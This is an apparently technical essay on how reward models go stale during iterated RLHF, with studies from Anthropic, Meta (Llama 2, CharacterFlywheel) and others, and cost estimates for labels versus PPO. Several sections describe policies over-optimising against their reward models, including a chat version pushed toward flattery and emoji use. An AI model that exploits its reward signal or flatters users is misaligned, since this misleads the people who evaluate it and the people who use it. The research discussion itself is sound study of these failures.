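The experiment rules out the amount of data and the training settings as explanations, but leaves some doubt about whether the benefit came from newer answers. Bai and colleagues warn that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that its quality probably improved, so the later labels might have been better regardless of which model wrote the answers. They also note that experienced crowdworkers may have started choosing more unusual topics, which could have had the opposite effect.

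The two runs also used different prompts. Anthropic took training prompts from the comparisons, so the policy trained on the mixture was also trained on prompts from later conversations. Because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, the experiment can't isolate the weekly policies' contribution. A stricter test would have had the same crowdworkers judge answers from the original model and the latest policy in the same weeks.

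The accuracies in the table don't settle the matter either, because they all come from one reward model trained on all three sources. They mainly reflect how hard it is to rank better answers, though the smaller number of online labels may also have contributed.

Even the final reward model overestimated how much its policy had improved. Anthropic had crowdworkers compare successive versions of the policy from one training run and computed Elo scores from their choices. It then converted the reward model's scores into Elo points, at about 174 per point of reward. The predicted improvement was much larger than the improvement calculated from the crowdworkers' choices.

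One might take the whole gap as a sign that the reward model was out of date, but Bai and colleagues identify three possible causes:

- **Different conversations.** For the prediction, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworker test, the two models being compared wrote all the replies between them.
- **Scores that don't add up.** Suppose A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C. Each gap predicts an 88% preference, and both predictions may be right. The scores then imply that people prefer A to C 98% of the time, which may be too high.
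- **Errors by the reward model.** It may simply misjudge how people would compare the policy's answers.

To separate these causes, the researchers applied the reward model to the conversations from the crowdworker test. Its estimate of the improvement fell considerably, so the difference between the two kinds of conversation explained a significant part of the gap. They then counted only which answer scored higher, ignoring by how much, but this changed little. Staleness could explain some of the remaining gap, but so could other errors.

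This distribution shift is in the conversations leading up to an answer, and is different from the shift that defines staleness. It would make the prediction misleading even for a reward model with fresh labels. Retraining on the latest answers would not remove it if developers kept measuring progress with old conversations.

Updating a reward model in rounds also means that it lags behind the policy, whatever the schedule. Each reward model is trained on the previous policy's answers but scores those of the policy that trains against it. Shorter rounds reduce the difference between the two policies, but the last policy still trains against a reward model that was not trained on its answers.

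### Meta's weekly batches

Meta collected labels on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches totalling 1,418,091 comparisons, covering helpfulness and safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how strongly they preferred one to the other. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The first seven weeks supplied only a fifth of the total.

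This growth came partly from Meta hiring more annotators and from annotators getting faster with practice, so it doesn't mean that the reward model needed 45 times as many labels by the end. The average comparison also grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations.

As Meta's policy improved, its answers changed, and Touvron and colleagues write that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not trained on the new ones. They therefore considered it important to label answers from the latest policies before each new round of tuning. They cite earlier research for the claim about accuracy and do not report how quickly their own reward models deteriorated.

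Meta collected labels weekly but apparently did not train a new policy each week. Over the project it trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, an average of almost three batches of labels per version. The paper does not report weekly policies or specify which batches went into which version. Anthropic, by contrast, updated its policies on a weekly schedule.

Like Anthropic, Meta kept earlier data. It first trained its reward models on public preference datasets because it had too few labels of its own, and it continued to include those datasets later. They contained answers from other models, while the researchers wanted the reward models to learn preferences about Llama 2-Chat's answers. But the researchers saw no harm from including the older data and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit.

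After training a new policy, Meta used both it and the previous one to write answers for the next batch of labels. This made the answers more varied, and the same labels could be used to compare the two policies. The researchers also checked their policies with a separate reward model trained on public data, in case their own had started rewarding answers that people did not like. They had not seen the two reward models diverge, and suggested that the regular updates may have helped.

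As the policies improved, annotators found it harder to choose between answers. The share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 weeks, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to more pairs containing two good answers. But it was also asking annotators to write more complex prompts over the same weeks, so policy quality was not the only thing that changed between batches.

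Near-ties can lower a reward model's measured accuracy. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on 54.7% of the near-ties. If 10% of all pairs moved from the first group to the second, overall accuracy would fall by 2.6 percentage points even if the reward model stayed the same.

Meta thought that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different answers mattered most for improving the policy. Anthropic had gone further and discarded its crowdworkers' weakest preferences. As the policy improves, developers get fewer clear preferences from the same number of comparisons.

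Lambert writes that the need for on-policy preference data "is not well documented", and cites the early Claude and Llama 2 reports as examples of projects where several rounds of training helped. Meta's report describes the practice in detail, but it includes no experiment like Anthropic's, with equal amounts of old and fresh data, so the improvement from one version to the next could have come partly from having more labels.

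### The same need without PPO

Until RLHF-V4, Meta trained its policies only with rejection sampling. For each prompt, the largest model generated several answers, the best available reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring one. Meta also trained the smaller models on the largest model's selected answers. After RLHF-V4, it added PPO, starting from the policy produced by rejection sampling.

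Rejection sampling takes all its samples from a fixed policy before fine-tuning starts, whereas PPO updates the policy as it samples. This makes rejection sampling simpler to run, and it doesn't need a value model. But it still shifts the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose the policy writes ten answers to each prompt and learns to reproduce exactly the kind that scores highest. Its typical answer would previously have been the best of ten. If developers repeat this with the same reward model, its typical answer would originally have been the best of a hundred. Such answers were rare when people labelled the first policy's output, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn which of them are good. Repeated rejection sampling therefore creates a need for new labels, just as PPO does.

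Meta's researchers noticed that repeating the procedure made their two algorithms, rejection sampling and PPO, more alike. Rejection sampling uses answers from a fixed policy within a round, but the next round starts from a better policy, so over several rounds the answers change much as they would under PPO.

Over repeated rounds of RLHF, the model also lost some abilities, even though new preference labels kept the reward model current. Up to RLHF-V3, Meta selected training answers only from the previous version of the model. RLHF-V3 was better overall but worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions, which the researchers say largely fixed the problem.

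InstructGPT used PPO with mostly older labels, while Meta kept paying for new labels through several model versions trained without PPO. Dropping PPO would have saved Meta some engineering work, but Meta's stated reason for collecting new labels before each round would still have applied.

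## How quickly does a reward model lose accuracy, and how much does retraining restore?

In autumn 2024, a reward model at Meta picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of pairs from its newest batch of labels, but only 57.2% of pairs from the next batch, dated 25 days later. After Meta retrained on that batch, accuracy on it rose to 72.1%. Some of the drop probably came from changes in the product and the prompts. In simulations that hold both fixed, fresh labels still help, but they don't stop the policy from eventually exploiting its reward model.

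### Four reward models and four batches of labels

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. People use the model to talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, Meta ran a round of RLHF on recent conversations, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

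For static labels, annotators read an existing conversation and compared two possible final answers. For interactive labels, they chatted with a character and compared its answers at every turn. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly, first for static labels and then for interactive labels. Each reward model was also trained on all earlier batches.

| Newest batch in training | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch |
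|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

On static labels, the September reward model's accuracy fell to 57.2% on the October batch, from 72.5% before. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On interactive labels, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, barely better than guessing.

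Each column compares old and new reward models on the same batch, so harder pairs in later batches can't explain the gap between them. On the October batch, the September reward model was about 15 points behind its successor on static labels and 14 on interactive ones. On the December batch, the November reward model was about 12 points behind on both types of label.

Retraining did little harm to accuracy on older batches. The December reward model ranked the September pairs slightly more accurately than the September model did. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so that labels from different months didn't contradict each other.

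The reward models did not get steadily worse with age. The September model scored 57.2% on October's static labels and 57.5% on December's, so nearly all the loss came in the first month. If a slowly changing policy were the only cause, accuracy should have kept falling. Each batch seems to have had its own features, which a reward model learned only by training on that batch.

Memorisation could produce the same pattern. In describing these results, Nie and colleagues do not say whether Meta kept the test pairs out of training. If Meta didn't, each reward model's accuracy was inflated on the batches it had trained on.

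In another of their experiments, they did split the data, and training helped much less. Three annotators judged each pair. Reward models trained on part of this data agreed with a single annotator's choice on 59% to 60% of the remaining pairs, compared with 59% for a baseline without that training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%. These results show that one annotator's choice per pair can be too noisy to reveal whether retraining has helped. They don't prove that memorisation inflated the earlier figures, because the pairs and labels differ from those in the table.

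### What else changed between batches

Meta was changing its product as well as its policy. Version 9 (V9) could create images on request, and V10 could also add them without being asked. The questions put to annotators changed as Meta added features and found new faults. Meta also collected extra preference pairs in Hindi, because the reward model favoured English answers even when the user wrote in Hindi.

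The conversations changed too, because Meta drew many of them from recent user traffic. Not all the answers came from the latest policy, since Meta took them from a pool of policies or had a model rewrite them according to experts' instructions. A change of annotators could also have lowered accuracy, because they often disagreed about which answer was more engaging.

Changes in the prompts are hard to separate from changes in the policy because the prompt in a chat includes the earlier conversation, half of which the deployed policy wrote. Meta could have separated them by having the September and December policies each answer conversations from both months, and asking the same annotators to judge all the answers. If the September reward model did well on the September policy's answers to December conversations but badly on the December policy's, the change in answers would explain the loss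 of accuracy.

Meta was also optimising for engagement rather than helpfulness. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each version by how much people used it. People's taste in jokes or role-play may change faster than their judgement of whether a set of instructions works, so a reward model for an ordinary assistant might last longer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* suggests that tasks with an answer key may be more stable still, since longer answers did not earn more reward in its short training run.

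### Fresh labels with everything else held fixed

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) avoids most of these complications by simulating the labellers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provides every label, so the standard of quality never changes. The policy has 410 million parameters, and the retrained reward models have 70 million or 160 million.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the large reward model picks the better one. The researchers then train a new small reward model and run PPO against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. They repeat most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

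In one version, each small reward model learns only from the newest 1,000 labels, and each policy starts again from the original fine-tuned model. The reward model in round four has no more labels than the one in round one, but its labels cover answers from a trained policy. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended up below zero on the large reward model's scale. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The researchers repeated this version only four times, but the result is good evidence that fresh answers themselves matter, because the number of labels, the labeller and the starting policy were the same in each round.

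For most methods, these gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four with every method. The researchers also compared the whole distribution of the small reward model's scores with that of the large one, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions grew more alike at first and then moved apart again at high KL divergence, although each new reward model was useful over a longer distance than the last.

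These are very small models, and a reward model of 70 million parameters may be too small to reproduce the judgements of one a hundred times its size. New labels would not fix that limitation, which may account for some of the error left after four rounds. Real labellers also disagree with one another, which a single simulated labeller does not capture.

### What to do with old labels and old policies

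Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on only the newest labels, on all labels so far, or on a sample drawn across all rounds that was the same size as one round's labels. Using all the labels worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

By the fourth round, however, the reward model trained on everything had 4,000 labels and the others had 1,000. Comparing the newest labels with the mixed sample is fairer, and the mixture was only slightly better. Old labels seem to help mainly by adding to the total. Keeping them requires no further labelling but more computation, since four rounds involve 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 training examples instead of 4,000.

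The researchers also tried combining the old reward models by averaging their scores or parameters. With the smaller reward models, this was no better than using the newest one alone. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, both averaging the scores and using the lowest score came close to training on all the labels by the fourth round.

A new reward model did not repair a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true quality never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting policy and its trained policy worked better, but it still could not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's policy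 training.

### How far to train before the next update

Over-optimisation can happen even when a developer regularly retrains its reward model, as it did with the twelfth version of Meta's model (V12). Before deploying a version, Meta calculates its win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new version's answer above the previous version's answer to the same prompt. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. V12 reached 70.7% on conversations from users, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing.

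Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test, randomly giving some users the new version and others the current one. Engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used the product at all, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used it, rose by only 0.05%. The previous version had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. Meta now tries to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%, and treats a large difference between user and internal conversations as a warning. The next three versions stayed below 65%, and engagement improved again.

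One failure is weak evidence for a limit of 65%. Nie and colleagues also cite V12 as a reason not to train the policy directly on models that predict user behaviour, such as whether someone will give a thumbs-up. Those models had learned to favour flattery, for example, because people often gave a thumbs-up when saying goodbye. So V12 may have failed partly because of what it was rewarded for, not only because training went too far.

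With a limit of this kind, large improvements take several rounds. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. A policy that people prefer to the original 90% of the time needs a gap of about 2.2, which would take six rounds at 60% or four at 65%. This assumes that the gaps add up from round to round and that people's preferences match the reward model's win rates. If the reward model overestimates each improvement, more rounds would be needed.

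Meta also tested the effect of old prompts by training one version of the policy with reinforcement learning on prompts from either the latest model's traffic or earlier versions' traffic. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. That gain in depth is nearly as large as the 11.2% that Meta measured for the whole of V14.

This test concerns stale prompts, not stale labels. A developer with a deployed product can take new prompts from its logs without paying anyone to compare answers. Teams often update the prompts and the reward model at the same time, as Anthropic did in its controlled experiment, so some of the benefit developers attribute to a new reward model may come from the newer prompts.

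Prompts can also cause a problem that retraining the reward model won't solve. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues explain that the policy copies the style of earlier turns in a conversation, so Meta now cleans up the prompts too.

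### Should the reward model and the policy come from the same model?

A reward model can be a poor guide even when its labels cover the right answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models to test whether a high score on the benchmark leads to a better policy.

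Every run started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-following model from the Allen Institute for AI. Some reward models were built on Tulu models and others on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both families come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The table compares reward models trained on the same preference data with the same settings. "Best of 16" means best-of-n sampling from the unchanged policy, with n = 16.

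| Reward model built on | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two models) | 71.9 and 72.9 | 55.7 and 56.4 | 55.8 and 54.5 |

The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The Llama-based reward models did better on the benchmark and at choosing among the policy's original answers, but training against them barely improved the policy.

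The preference data included answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so the result can't be due to a lack of labels on the policy's starting answers. The Llama-based reward models may have become unreliable sooner as PPO changed the answers, but this is a guess, because Malik and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the trained policies' answers. They repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap.

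A mismatch in prompts did less damage. Two reward models built on Tulu learned only from Skywork, a preference dataset whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The resulting policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, while the nine policies trained with well-matched, reasonably accurate reward models scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

Malik and colleagues also had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. A developer who moves to a new base model may therefore need to rebuild the reward model on that base, even if the old one still does well on benchmarks. The developer can reuse the old labels, so rebuilding mainly requires computation.

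### When the policy shapes its own labels

In iterated RLHF, the policy's answers become the data for the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that ordinary training goes wrong because it ignores this. The paper describes the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by learning from labels on the policy's answers. The argument doesn't require the policy to plan.

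If training took the whole game into account, the effect of making an answer more common would have two parts. One is the score the answer gets now, which is all that PPO uses. The other is the steering term, which covers how labelling that answer would change the reward model and hence the policy's later scores. Together they give

effective reward(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

Here I(x, y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if it trained slightly more on this answer, and g is the direction that would most increase the average score of the policy's answers. Their product is negative if labelling the answer would lower the policy's later scores.

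Gauthier and colleagues simplify this by considering only how labelling an answer changes that answer's own score. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the steering term becomes

−(r − U) · s,

where U is the answer's true quality and s measures how easily its score changes during training. Overrated answers receive a penalty and underrated ones a bonus.

In the earlier example about length, the reward model gives a 300-word answer a score of 7, though its true quality is 3. It gives a 200-word answer a score of 5, though its true quality is 4. Ordinary training therefore favours the longer answer. If s is 1 for both, the effective rewards are 7 − 4 = 3 for the longer answer and 5 − 1 = 4 for the shorter one, so training favours the shorter one.

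Without the steering term, new labels correct the scores of overrated answers only after the policy has moved on to others the reward model has not yet learned to score accurately. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse and demonstrate it with a toy task in which an answer is a list of ten numbers and one list is best. They updated a small reward model 4,000 times as the policy changed. The policy approached the best answer at first and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept receiving accurate scores for new answers.

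The collapse depended on conditions that large developers can often avoid. It occurred when a reward model with two layers of 32 units trained on only the 50 most recent answers. With 256 units per layer, the collapse largely disappeared. Keeping every past answer also brought the policy close to the best one, though increasing the number kept from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Meta's chat project was better protected because it used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and kept its old labels.

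Wolf and colleagues consider whether repeated retraining eventually settles. It has settled when training a policy against the reward model, labelling the new answers and refitting produces the same reward model again. A known theorem guarantees this if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO can turn a small change into a large one, so the guarantee does not apply. In the length example, the straight line could keep switching direction forever if it is refitted each time to only the newest labels.

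To prevent collapse, Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the steering term back into training, a method they call foresighted policy optimisation. But the simplified term contains U, the true quality of an answer, which developers need a reward model to estimate because they don't know it. When s is 1, r − (r − U) equals U, so the correction amounts to replacing the reward model with the true quality.

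They therefore also propose a version that estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the method penalises that answer further, on the assumption that it is still overrated.

The researchers tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and they trained it on the one that scored highest, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the original Llama model took the place of human labellers. Another language model then compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions designed to test truthfulness.

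The version that used the simulated labeller's own judgements to correct the scores beat standard training on 63% of the questions where the judge chose a winner. The version a developer could use in practice won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. The researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

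The simulated labeller may also have made the first result look better than it should. It rated each answer by the probability the original Llama model assigned to it. Correcting the reward towards those ratings would tend to keep the policy close to where it started, which an ordinary KL penalty can do without any steering term.

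## What does keeping a reward model current cost, compared with running PPO?

Meta probably paid about $8 million for the preference labels used for Llama 2-Chat, according to an outside estimate by Nathan Lambert. One PPO run on the largest model probably cost between $2,000 and $150,000 in computing. Meta has published neither figure, but the labels would have cost more than a single run even if Lambert's estimate were ten times too high. The gap is smaller if the cost of PPO includes failed runs and engineers' salaries. For a group that uses free public labels, PPO is the larger expense.

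A developer's spending on labels and rounds can be written as

total = N·p + k·c,

where N is the number of labels, p is the price of each, k is the number of rounds after the first, and c is what each of those rounds adds. A developer who buys every label at the start, on the first policy's answers, pays only N·p. Spreading the same labels over several rounds also means retraining the reward model and the policy, keeping current models online for annotators, testing each new version, and paying a team to manage the process.

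A developer that stopped collecting fresh labels would save k·c. It would save on N·p only if it had been buying extra labels to replace old ones, or if it switched to labels someone else had already paid for.

### The price of the labels

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, estimated in his newsletter Interconnects that the model's preference data cost $20 million to $25 million at market rates. That first estimate was too high because he had confused conversations with comparisons. Annotators often compare answers at several points in one conversation, and he assumed an average of four comparisons per conversation. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* corrected the estimate to about $8 million, or $5.64 for each of the 1,418,091 comparisons.

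The size of the correction is also uncertain. A note on the original post gives the error as a factor of two. In a later podcast interview, Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, Lambert gave it as a factor of four and put the cost at $6 million to $8 million, or possibly more. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million.

Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025) gives a higher range of about $5 to $20 per label, which would put the cost of Llama 2's labels at $7 million to $28 million. The top of that range conflicts with the same article's estimate of $10 million to $20 million for all of Llama 2's post-training (everything after the initial training on text), including staff. If post-training cost at most $20 million, Meta can't have paid more than about $14 per label.

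Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, calculated a much lower price of $0.67 per human label. They applied Google Cloud's list price for classification tasks, which averaged about $0.11 per 50 words, to 304 words, the combined length of a Reddit post and two summaries.

Llama 2's annotators had more to read, with an average of about 1,030 tokens per comparison, counting the conversation and both answers. That is roughly 775 words at three-quarters of a word per token, which would cost $1.70 at the same list price. Lee and colleagues assume that the labeller only reads, but Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts and recorded how strongly they preferred one answer. Lee and colleagues also leave out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts.

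| Basis of the estimate | Price per label | Cost of Llama 2's labels |
|---|---|---|
| List price for short summaries (Lee and colleagues) | $0.67 | $1.0 million |
| The same list price, adjusted for length | $1.70 | $2.4 million |
| Lambert's corrected estimate, 2023 | $5.64 | $8 million |
| Lambert's original estimate, 2023 | $14.10 | $20 million |
| Lambert's later range, 2025 | $5 to $20 | $7 million to $28 million |

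The highest price estimate is 30 times the lowest, largely because the estimates cover different work. Lambert told Latent Space that preference data costs rise roughly in proportion to the time each task takes, and that every extra button on the annotator's screen adds to them.

Later rounds can cost more per label. Meta's comparisons grew longer over the 14 weeks. If Meta had paid by the word, counting both answers, its price per label would have risen by 79%.

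### What a labelling contract involves

Many laboratories buy labels from specialist vendors such as Scale AI. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. At $5 to $20 per label, that buys 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons.

In the first weeks, while the laboratory and the vendor are still refining the instructions, the laboratory usually has to discard more of the data for poor quality. If the six batches are equal in size and the laboratory discards half of the first two, each usable label costs a fifth more, or $6.77 instead of $5.64. By the fourth or fifth week, the new labels should be visibly improving the model. If they aren't, the contract continues anyway, and annotators keep comparing answers from models the laboratory has little confidence in.

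Postponing the work is difficult because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. A lab that wants specialists in mathematics or programming has to book them weeks in advance. It also needs its training software and tests ready before the first delivery, since data it can't use immediately often goes stale. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of labels probably never contribute to a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of the work.

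A 2024 post on Interconnects suggests that laboratories work in rounds mostly for practical reasons. Vendors deliver the data in batches, and small training runs show early whether a project is going well. A laboratory whose reward model never went stale might still train several times, so only part of the cost k·c comes from keeping the reward model current.

### What the rounds added for Llama 2-Chat

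Meta hasn't published the extra cost of its 14 weekly batches and five policy versions, but its paper has enough detail for a rough estimate.

Retraining the reward model was cheap. According to Touvron and colleagues, pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens took 1,720,320 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s, or 0.86 GPU-hours per million tokens. The reward model processes each conversation twice, once with each answer, so one pass through all of Meta's comparisons covers about 2.3 billion tokens. At the same efficiency, that pass would take a reward model of the same size about 1,950 GPU-hours, or $3,900 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

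Retraining the reward model every week on all the labels collected so far would take about 8,100 GPU-hours in total, or $16,000. Meta had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so retraining both would cost about $32,000, which is $25,000 more than training each once. Public data and less efficient training would raise the cost, but even ten times that amount would be 4% of an $8 million label bill.

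The table estimates what the 13 rounds after the first added.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining two reward models | Every week, on all labels so far | $25,000 |
| Training four more policies | Each costs as much as a 37-hour PPO run on 256 GPUs | $75,000 |
| Keeping two models online for annotators | 8 GPUs each for 14 weeks | $75,000 |
| Human evaluation of four more policies | 4,000 prompts, three judgements each at $5.64 | $270,000 |
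| Staff | 10 people for 14 weeks, at $400,000 each per year | $1,080,000 |

The figure of eight GPUs per model is a recommendation from the AI company Hugging Face, as reported by Interconnects. The evaluation is modelled on Meta's final one, which used just over 4,000 prompts and three raters per prompt. Meta probably spent less on earlier versions, because it used its reward models to choose between candidates and asked people to judge only the major ones. The number of staff is based on Lambert's suggestion, in the first post, that RLHF of this kind needs at least six to ten people, partly because managing vendors takes so much time. The salary is an assumption.

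These items add up to about $1.5 million, or $117,000 per round, so the formula becomes

1,418,091 × $5.64 + 13 × $117,000 ≈ $9.5 million.

Staff account for most of the cost of the rounds. Their cost is also the least certain, because Meta would have needed some of these people even if it had bought all the labels at once. Without staff, each round adds only about $34,000.

The time spent waiting is harder to express in dollars. Lee and colleagues call periodic retraining of the reward model time-consuming, and Meta's labelling took 14 weeks. At the final week's pace, annotators could have produced all the comparisons in less than six weeks. But Meta was still hiring and training annotators in the early weeks, and a single large purchase of comparisons would have faced the same delay.

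Old labels can also lose value as the policy changes. Lambert told Latent Space that the first batch isn't really useful for training by the time the fifth arrives, but added that nobody really knows. Meta's loss would have been small, because the first four batches contained only 6% of the comparisons, worth about $500,000.

A lab may lose more when it moves to a new model. Interconnects reports that Lambert's former team at Hugging Face tried, on a small paid contract, to reuse one model's preference data for another and failed. Meta used about as much preference data for Llama 3.1 as for Llama 2, so it may have had to pay for much of the labeling again.

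### The price of a PPO run

Meta trained its models with PPO for 200 to 400 iterations. On the 70-billion-parameter model, each iteration took about 330 seconds, so a run lasted between 18 and 37 hours. The policy generated 512 answers per iteration, or about 205,000 in the longest runs.

Touvron and colleagues don't state how many GPUs they used, but we can estimate a minimum from memory requirements. A model needs about 16 bytes per parameter during training and 2 if it is frozen. If the policy, value model, reference model and both reward models had 70 billion parameters each, they would need about 2.7 terabytes, or 34 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for calculations.

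| GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | 200 iterations | 400 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | $2 | $2,300 | $4,700 |
| 256 | $2 | $9,400 | $18,800 |
| 1,024 | $2 | $37,500 | $75,100 |
| 1,024 | $4 | $75,100 | $150,200 |

On 256 GPUs, the longer run takes about 9,400 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of the pretraining total. Keeping two models online for annotators for 14 weeks would take four times as many GPU-hours as that run.

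Each of these figures covers one successful run. Lambert told Latent Space that published computing costs usually describe one run, while teams do tens or hundreds. A hundred PPO runs would cost about $1.9 million at $18,800 each, or $15 million at the highest price in the table.

These costs also leave out engineers' time. Meta had split its models across many GPUs in a way that suited training but made generating answers about 20 times slower. Its engineers largely solved the problem by copying the full model to each machine before generation and clearing the copy from memory afterwards. The paper doesn't report how long they took to work this out. A year of one engineer's time, at $400,000, costs as much as 21 of the longer runs on 256 GPUs.

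### How far the comparison holds

Meta's labels almost certainly cost more than any one PPO run. Even the length-adjusted list price of $2.4 million would pay for 16 runs at $150,000 each. With $8 million, Meta could have paid for more than 400 of the longer runs on 256 GPUs.

It is less certain that the labels cost more than PPO as a whole. If Meta did 100 runs at $18,800 each and employed five engineers for a year to make PPO work, the total would be about $3.9 million. That is half of Lambert's estimate for the labels but more than the list price.

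The answer also depends on which labels count as upkeep. If Meta would have bought 1.4 million labels anyway, working in rounds added only about $1.5 million, and PPO could easily have cost more than that. If it bought most of them to keep up with a changing policy, upkeep probably cost more than PPO. Staleness wasn't the only reason to buy more labels, since Meta's reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

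Touvron and colleagues at Meta describe reinforcement learning as highly effective, particularly given its "cost and time effectiveness". They stopped collecting human-written example answers after 27,540, because the model's own answers were often as good, and suggested putting more annotation effort into preference labels.

### Large laboratories and small groups

A large laboratory can use the same PPO software for many models, so the engineering cost per model falls over time. The labeling cost per model doesn't fall this way if each new model needs fresh labels. Labels are therefore likely to become the larger expense for a laboratory that trains a new model every few months, even if PPO was expensive to set up.

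The costs of labels and PPO are closer for a company with a single $500,000 labeling contract. That is as much as one engineer costs for 15 months, so a team that needs two engineers for most of a year to get PPO working would spend more on PPO than on labels.

For a group that trains once on free public labels, N·p and k·c are both zero, and PPO accounts for most of its RLHF spending. At 7 billion parameters each, the same five models would fill at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs. If running costs are proportional to model size, a long run would cost about $1,900. Engineering would cost far more, since one month of an engineer's time costs about $33,000 at the same salary.

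Lambert writes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human preference data. Such a team accepts a less accurate reward signal rather than buying fresh labels, so giving up PPO would save it nothing on upkeep, though it would save most of its RLHF budget. As of 2026, no open model had been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

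A project can be expensive even without human labels. The Allen Institute for AI bought no human data for Tülu 3, but Interconnects estimates that the project cost more than $1 million.

### Spending on human data since 2024

Labs have spent far more on human data since Llama 2, but it is unclear how much of this goes towards preference labels. A 2024 post on Interconnects, which drew partly on rumours, put Meta's spending on preference data for Llama 3.1 at $10 million to $20 million or more. The newsletter later estimated the model's total post-training cost at over $50 million, with a team of about 200 people. If each person cost $400,000 a year, the team would cost $80 million a year, so salaries may have grown faster than spending on labels.

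Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, found that the estimated 2024 revenues of major labelling companies were about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year. For Llama 2, the labels cost about 2.3 times as much as pretraining the largest model, assuming $8 million for the labels and $3.4 million for pretraining at $2 per GPU-hour.

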